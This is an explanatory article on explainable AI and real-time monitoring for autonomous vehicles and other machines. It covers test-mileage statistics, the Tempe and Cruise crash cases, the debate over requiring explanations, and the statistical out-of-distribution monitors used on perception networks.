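# Explainable AI and Real-Time Monitoring as Safety Requirements for Autonomous Systems

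## Autonomous systems, their learned components and the terms of safety engineering

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts without a person controlling each action. Examples include self-driving cars, drones, crewless ships, warehouse robots and some industrial arms. Most of them now depend on machine learning, in which engineers fit part of the software to examples instead of writing it as rules. Learning makes the machines more capable but also harder to show to be safe, because nobody can fully specify what the learned part should do or test it in every situation it will meet. Safety engineers therefore ask for explainable AI and real-time monitoring in addition to testing before release. Explainable AI is a family of methods that give people reasons for a system's outputs. In real-time monitoring, a component checks the system continuously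 while it runs.

### From a sensor reading to a movement

Most of these machines repeat a cycle that Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues call "sense-understand-decide-act" in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, the report of an April 2024 expert seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. When a car comes up behind a cyclist on a city street, for example, its lidar, a sensor that measures distance, sends out a pulse of laser light that bounces off the cyclist's back and returns. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical stages through which such a reading then passes.

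The sensing layer collects the lidar return together with camera images, radar echoes, wheel-speed counts and satellite positions. A localisation layer compares these measurements with a stored map to work out where the car is, so that the return's distance from the bumper can be converted into a position on the road. Perception groups the return with nearby returns, labels the group "cyclist" and estimates its position and speed. Prediction extends the cyclist's path several seconds ahead, perhaps with one forecast going straight on and another going around a parked van. Planning uses these forecasts to pick a safe and comfortable trajectory, and control turns it into steering, throttle and brake commands.

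Timescales differ along the chain. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, separates operational functions such as emergency braking, which take milliseconds, from tactical functions such as overtaking, which take seconds. Errors in one stage also affect the stages after it. If perception labels the cyclist as a roadside sign, prediction forecasts no movement, and the planner steers too close even if it has no defect of its own.

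Carmakers have been moving away from this modular design. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, attributes the move to brittle interfaces between modules. Engineers tune each module to its own score, and a better detection score may do little to improve the driving. End-to-end training instead adjusts all the stages together, based on the final driving behaviour. Tesla went furthest in 2024, when version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single neural network. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, developers commonly train such a model in two phases. They first train it to copy competent human drivers, then use numerical rewards for safe outcomes to improve how it handles rare and dangerous situations, many of them simulated.

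The choice of design affects what anyone can check. A modular car produces intermediate results that a person can read and a program can test, such as objects, labels and speeds, whereas a single network from camera to steering wheel need not produce any. In *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the robotaxi company Waymo describes a design between the two. Its components exchange embeddings, which are long lists of numbers with no fixed human meaning, and training signals flow through the whole model. But the model also outputs objects, their attributes and the layout of the road, and a separate validation layer on board the car checks each trajectory that the learned part generates. Waymo presents this as an advantage over pure end-to-end designs, but gives no figures for how often the layer rejects a trajectory or how often a rejection is correct.

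Other machines run the same cycle under different physical conditions. A ship senses with radar as well as cameras, and it responds to its rudder so slowly that it must plan much further ahead than a car. A mobile robot in a warehouse moves slowly over a flat, known floor and can usually stop where it is. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes harder cases. One is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipe by sonar, without satellite positioning, through currents that its designers can only partly model. Another is a drone for inspecting mines, whose planned response to a lost signal is to retrace its path and land. A robot arm differs more from a car because its purpose is to make contact with objects, which a car must avoid. An arm for capturing space debris converts camera data into a three-dimensional point cloud, selects a grasping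 point and must close its gripper there with the right force.

### What a trained network is, and why a full specification is out of reach

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Each layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a table of weights W, adds a list of offsets b and applies a simple non-linear function σ:

h = σ(Wx + b)

The result h becomes the input of the next layer. The network takes in a camera image as pixel values and outputs scores, for example 0.93 for "cyclist". During training, an optimisation program sets the weights by adjusting them all a little at a time to reduce the average mismatch between the network's outputs and the correct labels for N example images. No engineer writes a rule that a cyclist has two wheels and a rider.

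An inspector therefore learns almost nothing about a network's behaviour from reading its code. The program consists of multiplications and additions that are much the same whether the network detects cyclists or tumours, and the behaviour depends on millions of weights that mean nothing individually. Nobody can list all the possible inputs, or say in advance what the right output would be for all of them. Randomness is not usually the problem. Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues point out in *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains* that a trained network can be deterministic, giving the same output every time for the same input.

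Established safety standards assume that engineers can specify what a component should do. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) shows that the functional-safety standard for road vehicles expects engineers to specify each component's behaviour fully and then verify each refinement against that specification. For learned perception, they cannot complete the first step. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) asks, "what is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) considers the dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", which read literally excludes someone in a wheelchair. Writing "person" instead fixes that problem, but an engineer still has to relate the word to pixels. *Fighting AI with AI* (2025) calls this mismatch between requirements in English and networks that process raw images a semantic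 gap. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses the same term for the difference between what designers intend a system to do and what they manage to specify.

The 2021 white paper accepts training data as the specification in cases where nothing else is available, but says the data must then meet the standards of any specification, including completeness. The 2018 paper rejects this. A trained model is correct on its training set almost by construction, so good performance there verifies very little, and the model may have learned incidental details of the examples. This objection seems stronger for machines that operate in open environments. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes road situations as an open long tail, with a few common cases and an endless, changing supply of rare ones, so no finite dataset can cover them all.

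Partial specifications are still possible. The 2017 analysis suggests a rule that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall. This rule cannot define a pedestrian, but it can filter out some false detections, and many monitors use rules of this kind. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) starts from the premise that complete formal specifications rarely exist. It proposes a research agenda in which large AI models draft formal requirements from regulations, incident reports and expert knowledge, and people and consistency checks validate them.

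### Faults, errors, failures and the meaning of safety

Safety engineers had terms for things going wrong long before systems used learned components. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gave the definitions that much of the field still uses. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or supposed cause of an error. In the cyclist example, a gap in the training data could be the fault, the label "sign" inside the car's software the error, and the dangerously close pass the failure. A fault can lie dormant for years, and many errors never cause a failure.

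For the most critical systems, Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues put the acceptable rate of dangerous failures around 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one in roughly 114,000 years of operation. They contrast this with 99% accuracy, which is considered excellent in ordinary machine learning. At that accuracy, a detector processing ten images a second would get 360 wrong every hour. Most of those errors would do no harm, because the detector would get the next image right a tenth of a second later. The rest of the system has to keep the remaining errors from becoming failures.

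Definitions of failure differ in how they treat incomplete specifications, a difference that matters for learned components. *Evolving Perspective of Safety, Reliability, and Security of Autonomous Systems* (Morozov, Grimstad and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure as external behaviour that deviates from the specification. By that definition, a network without a full specification could do a great deal of damage and hardly ever fail. Avizienis and colleagues avoid this problem by also counting a service as failed when the specification did not adequately describe the system's function. The European regulation, as adopted in 2022, instead divides safety into functional safety, which concerns hazards from malfunctions, and operational safety, which covers hazards without any system fault, such as a missed detection, fog or foreseeable misuse. Much of the danger from learned perception falls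 under operational safety.

Reliability, the continuity of correct service, also differs from safety, the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. Morozov and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car parked in a garage with an empty battery, which is safe but not reliable. Their second example is an industrial robot that works near people without safety sensors, which may be reliable and still put them at serious risk. The two goals conflict whenever a safety function stops a machine. Warehouse robots, for example, often halt when a person is nearby, which disrupts the work. Engineers also cannot measure safety on the learned component alone because, as Troubitsyna and colleagues insist, safety is a property of the whole system. The same detector might be good enough for a slow cart but inadequate for a car on a motorway.

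Engineers first limit the problem by restricting the conditions in which a system is designed to work. These conditions are its operational design domain (ODD), for instance one district, in dry weather, below a certain speed. A runtime monitor observes the system while it operates and raises an alarm or triggers a response when a condition on its ODD, sensor data or behaviour is broken. A fallback is the action that then replaces normal operation. For fully automated cars, the European regulation provides for a minimal risk manoeuvre, which stops the vehicle in a safe condition. Other machines slow down, or hand control to a simpler controller or a person.

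An explanation is information given to a person about why a system produced an output or action. It can sound plausible and still be wrong. "Braking for the cyclist" is faithful only if detecting the cyclist, rather than, say, a shadow on the road, caused the braking. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to enter the market, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a note by the law firm Sidley on a draft UN regulation. Because developers keep changing the software and the conditions of use, Troubitsyna and colleagues want the safety case to change with them.

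### What experts asked for in 2024

The demand across several industries for explanations and monitoring together is well documented in the findings of the 2024 International Workshop on Autonomous System Safety. According to Morozov and colleagues, this invitation-only meeting brought 30 participants from 23 organisations and 11 countries to Kraków on 23 June 2024; *Proceedings To The International Workshop On Autonomous Systems Safety IWASS 2024*, by Correa-Jullian, Grimstad and colleagues, gives 25 organisations. In two groups, researchers, regulators and companies discussed cars, ships, robots and industrial automation under five headings: deployments and incidents, human interaction, continuous safety assessment, trust in AI, and sensors.

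The participants wanted safety assurance to continue after the design stage. They asked for metrics that track safety performance before accidents happen, studies of near misses, and rigorous automated tests of over-the-air software updates, which can make a stable machine unstable. They also discussed ways to detect failing sensors and compensate for them in real time. Automation reduces operators' workload, but it encourages over-reliance, and operators' skills fade when the machine does the routine work. The participants hoped explainable AI would bring operators' trust to the right level and show why a system had departed from standard procedure to avoid a hazard.

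All of this comes from expert discussion at the workshop, not experiments, and Morozov and colleagues report agreement without saying how many participants agreed. They call explainable AI a key solution to fading skills and disengagement, but tests on real operators could overturn that judgement. The Dagstuhl seminar, two months earlier, had reached a similar position. Its participants called for real-time metrics after deployment and gave explainability priority, while conceding how hard it is to establish causes in current machine learning. The agreement between these two groups of specialists is good evidence of demand for both measures, but not that either prevents accidents.

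The workshop compares domains by how long a machine takes to respond, how structured its surroundings are and how much help it gets from infrastructure.

| Domain | Time | Surroundings | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea | Long delay between a command and its visible effect | Open | Limited support |
| Rail | Long stopping times | Structured | Strong support |
| Road | Rapid response to unpredictable events | Highly dynamic, with manual, assisted and automated driving mixed | Funding uncertain |

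Trains and ships respond slowly, so they need long-range forecasts. Tracks and signals make such forecasts fairly dependable for a train, while a ship has to rely largely on its own sensors. A car needs only a short forecast but has very little time to correct a bad one. Morozov and colleagues treat warehouses separately, as controlled settings with clearly defined tasks, and autonomous machines have spread fastest there.

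These differences affect both explainability and monitoring. At sea, an alarm has to come early, and an officer may then have time to read an explanation and act on it. In a driverless car, an explanation issued during an emergency would usually come too late to help, so the fallback has to be automatic, and the explanation is useful mainly to passengers, engineers and investigators afterwards. The categories are coarse, though. A ferry in a crowded harbour has far less time to react than a tanker in mid-ocean, and a robotaxi at walking pace in a car park can stop almost as easily as a warehouse robot.

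## The case for requiring explanations and monitoring, and the case against

The experts who met in Kraków wanted safety assurance to continue after the design stage. Test driving before release is not enough to provide that assurance for road deaths, as a short calculation shows.

### How many miles a test fleet would have to drive

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, worked out how far autonomous cars would have to drive without a failure to show that their failure rate is below some limit. Assume that a car has the same small probability F of a fatal failure in every mile, and that the miles are independent of one another. Its chance of driving n miles without a fatal failure is then (1 − F)ⁿ. Testers who have driven n miles and seen no failure can claim with confidence C that the true rate is below F once this chance has dropped to 1 − C,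 because a car as bad as F would have been unlikely to get so far. Setting (1 − F)ⁿ equal to 1 − C and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F) ≈ −ln(1 − C) / F

The approximation works because ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F when F is tiny. In 2013, US roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so F, the death rate per mile, is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3.0, and n is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

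That is the best case, in which nobody dies. To measure the death rate to within 20%, rather than just show that it is below a limit, the fleet would have to keep driving until about 96 people had died. At the human rate, this would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so the same formula gives only about 4 million miles without an injury. Before the cars go on sale, a developer can therefore learn a good deal about injuries from test driving, but almost nothing about deaths.

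Kalra and Paddock wrote when Google's fleet, which later became Waymo, had driven 1.3 million miles. Waymo (2026) counted more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026, and the company put the figure at 271.3 million by the end of June. That is very close to 275 million, but that requirement assumes no deaths. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), a review of the company's crash reports, describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a turning Waymo in September 2025, was thrown into the path of another car and died. The Waymo may have done nothing wrong, but the human benchmark also counts deaths regardless of fault. Allowing for one death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and each further death raises it more. At roughly 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would reach the one-death figure in spring 2027. The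 company says it has not yet driven enough to detect a statistically significant difference in deaths.

Even with enough miles, the calculation would rest on assumptions that real fleets break. The formula treats F as fixed, but Waymo keeps changing its software and pools the miles from all releases because each release alone has too few. The result applies only to roads and weather like those in the data, and none of the cities in Waymo's data gets appreciable snow. The formula also assumes that failures are independent, but they are not when cars share software and servers. In early April 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese service Apollo Go stopped all over Wuhan at once, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. Apollo Go had announced 118 million driverless miles that February, but the Chinese government publishes no crash data, so outsiders cannot use those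 miles as evidence for or against the service's safety.

### Why check a machine while it runs

The argument for monitoring is that any safety case made in advance depends on assumptions about the system's surroundings, and in an open world some of those assumptions will eventually be false. An onboard monitor must therefore detect when an assumption no longer holds, early enough to act.

SafeTRANS's *Roadmap on Foundations for Safety and Explainability of AI based Safety-Critical Applications* (2023), written by German researchers with engineers from companies such as Bosch and Siemens, gives two examples in which the safety case is sound only while a monitor works. Designers might approve a motorway function only for stretches without roadworks, in which case the car must recognise the first signs of roadworks in time for the driver to take over safely. They might also build a roundabout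 function on the statistical expectation that drivers keep to their lanes. In a city where drivers do not, the car needs a check that detects the unusual behaviour and disables the function.

Monitoring can also expose designers' mistaken assumptions about the machine. Farrell and colleagues report a space-debris project in which engineers wrote 20 requirements for a grasping arm, covering matters such as contact location and force. The engineers injected faults in simulation and on a physical testbed, and runtime monitors detected them. The experiments also showed that some requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation ran into the limits of the real hardware. These results are useful, although the engineers knew what kinds of fault to look for because they had injected the faults themselves.

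One of two serious objections to relying on monitors is that a monitor may share the weaknesses of the component it checks. SafeTRANS points out that neural networks tend to be overconfident on inputs unrelated to their task, and it calls reliable confidence on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs an unsolved problem. A monitor that relies on the network's own confidence score could therefore fail to raise an alarm when one is most needed.

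The other objection is that the fallback, stopping the vehicle, can itself be dangerous. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. Unable to continue, it stopped in the right-hand lane about 30 metres past an entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Two minutes and 18 seconds later an SUV tried to drive around it and hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. The Waymo had correctly ended a trip outside its operational design domain, but stopping in the lane created the hazard. In March 2026 a passenger in Miami reported that another Waymo had braked abruptly at the edge of its permitted area and blocked a highway ramp for 45 minutes.

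Understanding AI examined 78 crashes involving driverless Waymos between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026 in which someone was hurt or an airbag opened. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The reviewers concluded that when Waymo's software made a mistake, it had almost always been too cautious, either stopping in the wrong place or staying there too long. Stopping is also often the wrong response on a freeway, and a drone cannot stop in the air for long, so a monitoring requirement is incomplete unless it also covers what the machine does after an alarm.

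### Four uses of an explanation

The case for requiring explanations is harder to assess because people want them for different purposes. An engineer wants to find a defect, an assessor wants grounds for approving a system, an operator needs to know whether to step in, and an investigator wants to know why people were hurt. These purposes differ greatly in how much time is available and how much damage a wrong explanation can do.

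| Use | Time available | Effect of a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging by engineers | Days or weeks | Wasted work, until a test shows the mistake |
| Certification by assessors | Months, before release | Unjustified confidence in the whole fleet |
| Supervision by an operator | Seconds, or minutes if the machine has stopped | A harmful intervention, or none |
| Investigation after an accident | Months | The real cause stays in place |

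Two well-documented crashes show how much these differences matter.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver behind the wheel struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the software's output from the car's logs in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

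| Seconds before impact | What the software inferred | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detection, labelled "vehicle", outside the car's path | Continued at about 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Lidar detection, labelled "other", not moving | No change |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Label alternating between "vehicle" and "other"; predicted to stay still or to travel along the lane to the left | No change |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | "Bicycle", first static, then travelling along the lane to the left | No change |
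| 1.5 | Unknown object, static, partly in the car's path | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | "Bicycle", fully in the car's path | Held back emergency action for one second |
| 0.2 | The same | Sounded an alert and began to slow |

The sensors had detected Herzberg in good time. The prediction software failed because it discarded an object's earlier movements whenever the object's label changed, so it treated her as a new object each time. Uber's designers had also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The engineers had added the one-second delay because false alarms were making the car brake unnecessarily, and they relied on the safety driver to handle real emergencies. The driver had been looking at a phone for much of the trip and looked up about a second before the impact.

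A monitor could very probably have prevented this death. An object that moves steadily towards the car's lane while its label changes several times in two seconds is suspicious, whatever it is. The car was nearly 50 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact, and a car doing 44 mph can stop in about 28 metres at a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, once the brakes are fully on. The car, a Volvo, also had its own independent emergency braking, but Uber switched it off during automated driving. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash with that system active, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. A camera that raised an alarm when the driver looked away would have addressed the driver's inattention, which the Board named as the probable cause. The Board named Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor.

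An explanation would have been useless to the driver, who had only just looked up when the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. A running commentary on a dashboard screen would have been one more distraction. Explanations would have been more useful for debugging. If engineers had asked why the predicted path kept jumping in earlier recordings of people crossing mid-block, the discarded history would have been easy to find. An assessor who asked how the software predicted the path of someone outside a crosswalk would have learned that it could not do so properly, but Arizona did not require such an assessment.

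Explanation clearly worked in the investigation. The Board could reconstruct the sequence without an explanation algorithm because the software was modular and recorded labels and predicted paths that people can read. With an end-to-end network, the investigators might have had only the video and the braking record.

### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her in front of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

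The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for the company, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the car's data for the firm's report of January 2024. The software had registered a collision but classified it as a side impact, for which the programmed response was to clear the lane by pulling over. One of the car's cameras had the woman's legs in view, but the software did not track them as part of a person. The side-impact classification explains the car's second movement, but the published findings do not give as detailed a sequence of inferences as those for Tempe.

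In this case a monitor did raise an alarm, and the fallback caused the additional harm. A better monitor would have compared the scene before and after the impact. The software had been tracking a pedestrian in front of the car, lost track of her at the moment of a collision, and had no reading of her walking away. Requiring the car to stay where it is until someone has accounted for every nearby person would have prevented the dragging, though probably not the first impact.

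Any fixed rule about whether a car should move after a collision will sometimes be wrong. In Scottsdale, Arizona, in November 2025, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which braked, ran over his foot and then stayed on it for more than eight minutes, until emergency crews lifted the car. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo's engineers may have learned from Cruise to be wary of moving after a collision.

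Explanations become useful for supervision once a car is standing still, because a remote operator then has time to look at the camera images and read why the software is about to move the car. The message "Side impact detected, pulling over" would have obviously contradicted a picture of a person's legs. But the operator could have helped only if the car had waited for an answer, so the explanation depended on a monitor and a fallback that gave the operator time to respond. Explanations are also useful in debugging. Engineers who tested the collision classifier on people lying close to the car, and checked what had produced each label, might have found the defect before October. After the crash, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how the software responds to collisions.

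The aftermath also shows that investigations are limited by what companies disclose. Cruise had video and logs of the dragging, but its employees did not clearly tell regulators about it in their first meetings. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits later that month. Even a perfect technical explanation would have made little difference while Cruise's employees left out the dragging.

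### The case against requiring explanations

Both crashes support monitoring more directly than explanation, and critics can use this to argue against requiring explanations. A pedestrian needs the car to stop. If developers can show from tests and service records that it does, and an independent monitor catches dangerous outputs, knowing why the network produced them seems unnecessary.

Crash rates can be measured without explaining any individual braking decision, and the service record is now substantial. By Waymo's own analysis, its cars had 82% fewer crashes involving any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer involving a serious injury or death. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, an outside study from IIHS, the insurance industry's road safety institute, found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile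 and 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. It found 71% to 76% fewer crashes in Los Angeles and Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

Before Waymo releases a new software version, it tests the version against acceptance criteria and sets out the reasons for release in a safety case. It does not treat the record alone as proof that a car is safe enough. The reasons for release differ from an explanation of why a network labelled an object as a cyclist. Much of the evidence comes from simulation. In reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, the simulated Waymo avoided every crash when it replaced the vehicle that started the collision, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the vehicle that had to respond.

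Another objection is that explanations may do harm. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, criticizes the common practice of training an opaque model and then fitting a second, simpler one to explain it. The simpler model could replace the original if the two agreed on every input, but if it is simpler because it leaves something out, it must be wrong on some. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time misleads its reader one time in ten, and the reader cannot tell which time. The usual heat maps, which mark the pixels that influenced an image label, have a related fault, because they do not show how the model used those pixels. A safety driver who finds such a heat map convincing may become less alert without good reason.

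Rudin wants developers to use models whose actual calculation a person can follow, such as short lists of rules. She disputes the belief that such models must be less accurate, arguing that a carefully built interpretable model often performs about as well as an opaque one when the data has meaningful variables.

How far Rudin's case applies to autonomous machines depends on the component. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by specialists from companies including Airbus, Renault and Thales, lists linear models as easy to interpret but poor on complex or high-dimensional problems, and neural networks as effective on them. A camera image has millions of pixel values, none of which means anything alone. Rudin and her colleagues have responded with image networks that justify a label by pointing to similar parts of training images, but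 a person must still judge in what way the parts are similar. Her case is stronger for planning, where the inputs can be objects, distances and speeds. It is stronger still for systems such as the hospital triage robot that Farrell and colleagues describe. The robot applies rules written by clinicians to vital signs, symptoms and patient details, so a clinician can check each recommendation before making the final decision.

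### Explanation as evidence

Defenders of explanation can concede most of these objections and still argue for requiring it, if they present it as evidence for a safety case rather than as a safety barrier. Such evidence can be partial, and engineers have time to check it against other evidence, whereas a barrier has to work every time, at the moment of danger.

Jia, McDermid and colleagues tried this in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2022). They applied explanation methods to a model that advises doctors when to take patients off a ventilator, and showed where the results belonged in a structured safety argument. They concluded that explanations are valuable in such an argument but cannot assure safety by themselves. A doctor has more time than a safety driver, but preparing a safety case before release is no more rushed for a car than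 for a medical model.

The mileage calculation strengthens this reply, because if test driving cannot show an acceptable death rate before release, a developer needs other evidence. Simulation helps, but only with situations that someone has thought to simulate. An explanation can suggest new ones. Suppose it indicates that a pedestrian detector relies on the stripes of a crosswalk. Engineers can remove the stripes from test images and see whether detection gets worse. If it does, they have found a defect that might have taken millions of miles of driving to appear. Otherwise, the explanation was wrong. Rudin's one-in-ten error is tolerable here because engineers test the explanation, but it would not be if an assessor accepted the explanation as proof.

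The critics' other claim, that an independent monitor makes explanations unnecessary, applies only to a monitor that has its own way of interpreting sensor data, as Volvo's emergency brake had. In Tempe, a monitor that checked planned paths against the driving software's list of objects would have approved the car's plan until 1.5 seconds before impact, because the list showed nothing in the way. In San Francisco, the same check would have found no person under the car. Where cost or weight rules out a second set of sensors and software, developers have more reason to find out what the shared perception system responds to.

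SafeTRANS takes a similar position. It writes in its roadmap that explainability "assumes system safety and complements this", and it relies mainly on design and analysis to establish safety. It also includes explanations among the materials engineers use to build a safety case. Delseny and colleagues likewise list explainability as one of seven main challenges for certification, alongside robustness and verifiability, without suggesting that it could replace them.

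By 2025 and 2026, few people in the debate opposed monitoring, and they disagreed mostly about explanation. Waymo's published case relies on tests, simulation and crash statistics. A 2026 report by Farrell and colleagues describes the assurance of autonomous systems as still unresolved, and includes a driving project that treats explainability as a property to verify alongside safety and fairness. Morozov and colleagues go furthest, calling explainability essential for trust and accountability. They note that people forgive human errors more readily than machine errors, and that ships and cars must meet standards that depend on the circumstances, such as "good seamanship" and "safe speed".

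That last point is a better argument than the appeal to trust, since an explanation can raise trust in an untrustworthy machine. No distance threshold fully captures good seamanship, so a court or investigator deciding whether an autonomous ship met that standard will need to know what its software detected and which alternatives it rejected. This is a reason to require records from which people can reconstruct a decision, even if nobody on the bridge reads an explanation while the ship is turning.

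## Monitors that check operating conditions, inputs and perception

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) sort monitors for learned perception into three kinds, according to the information they use and the danger they address. An operational design domain (ODD) monitor compares measured conditions, such as position or weather, with the limits that engineers set for the system. An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor compares the input, usually a camera image, with the training data. An out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor checks the network itself for signs that its output is wrong.

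Dario and colleagues, from the aerospace company Thales and French research institutes, tried all three on a system that finds the runway in camera images while an aircraft is landing. The system only has to find one type of object along a narrow flight path, so it is much easier to analyse than a car on a city street.

### ODD monitors: measured conditions against stated limits

An ODD monitor usually takes readings from sensors other than the camera. For the landing system, these are the aircraft's position, which satellite navigation could supply, and its attitude, from inertial sensors. Engineers set a lower limit l and an upper limit u for each condition c, and the monitor accepts an image only if

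lⱼ ≤ cⱼ ≤ uⱼ for every condition j

The monitor checks explicit rules. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, with no more than 10 degrees of roll. The monitor outputs yes or no, and after a no, an engineer can look up which limit the aircraft broke. The explicit rules also allow engineers to verify the monitor and submit it for certification.

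The method fails when nobody measures a relevant condition. The written ODD for the landing system also requires clear daylight, no fog and a fully visible runway. But the images came without weather data, so the monitor checked only position and attitude and would have accepted an approach in thick fog. Matching training data to the ODD is also difficult. Dario and colleagues trained their detector on LARD, a public image dataset for the same landing task, but found that only 64% of its 12,212 synthetic training images lay inside their ODD and discarded the rest. Even a complete ODD describes only the conditions in which the system should work, and a network can fail even when conditions are well within those limits.

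### OOD monitors: the input against the training data

An OOD monitor examines the image before the network processes it. To build a simple one, Dario and colleagues computed the brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and number of edges for each training image. They fitted a statistical curve to each property and cut off the extreme values, for example the outermost 1%. In operation, the monitor computes the same four numbers for every new image and rejects the image if any of them falls in a cut-off range.

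Such a monitor can detect changes in appearance, such as glare or sensor noise, but it does not check what the image shows. A picture of a motorway with ordinary brightness and a normal number of edges would probably pass. Detecting unfamiliar content requires a more complex monitor, such as an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then reconstructs it. The reconstruction is more accurate for inputs that resemble the training data, so a large error suggests that the input is unfamiliar. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* describes a monitor for ships in which a neural-network model of the vessel estimates its next state and an autoencoder predicts whether that state will be out of distribution. The drawback of using an autoencoder is that engineers then have a second learned component whose behaviour they cannot fully specify.

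Some changes are too gradual to show up in any single input. A lens that slowly clouds over may never produce an image strange enough to reject, even though the images as a whole have drifted away from the training data. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 publications, reports that engineers use this drift as a substitute for measuring accuracy, because the correct answers are often unavailable while a system is running. The substitute is imperfect because a network may cope well with drifting inputs, and its accuracy can also fall if the relationship between inputs and correct answers changes.

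### OMS monitors: signs that the model is failing

An OMS monitor uses the network's output or the values in its hidden layers, as do most of the methods that machine-learning researchers call OOD detectors. Dario and colleagues reclassify these methods as OMS monitors because either an unusual image or a network error on an ordinary one may trigger an alarm.

The simplest signal is the network's confidence. The last layer of a classifier computes a raw score fᵢ(x), called a logit, for each class i that the input x might belong to. Softmax confidence converts the logits to shares that add up to 1 and takes the largest:

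confidence(x) = maxᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

The monitor rejects inputs whose confidence is below a threshold. Developers choose the threshold from data, sometimes with conformal prediction, a method that offers statistical guarantees. Softmax confidence is limited because it depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose a network computes logits of 12, 4 and 3 for "cyclist", "pedestrian" and "sign" on one image, and 7, −1 and −2 on another. Its confidence is 99.95% for both, although all three logits are lower for the second image.

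The energy score keeps this information:

E(x) = −T log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)/T)

T is a constant, often set to 1. The two images then have energies of −12.0 and −7.0, and a monitor rejects inputs whose energy is too high. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) gives a real example, in which a network was 100% confident about a familiar image and 99% confident about one from an unrelated dataset. The energies were further apart, at −11.19 and −7.11. *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (2022), a paper on text classifiers, derives the relation between the two scores for T = 1:

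log confidence(x) = maxᵢ fᵢ(x) + E(x)

When one logit is much larger than the others, the energy is almost equal to minus that logit. The logit and the energy then cancel when the log of the confidence is calculated, so the confidence is close to 100% whatever the logits' size. But the energy score does not catch a misclassified input that produces a very large logit. For example, a shadow with a very large "cyclist" logit has low energy, so the monitor accepts it.

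Mahalanobis distance uses a hidden layer instead of the logits. Let z(x) be the list of values in that layer. From the training images, engineers compute the average μₖ of these values for each class k, and one covariance matrix S, which records how the values usually vary together. The score is the distance to the nearest class average:

M(x) = minₖ √[(z(x) − μₖ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z(x) − μₖ)]

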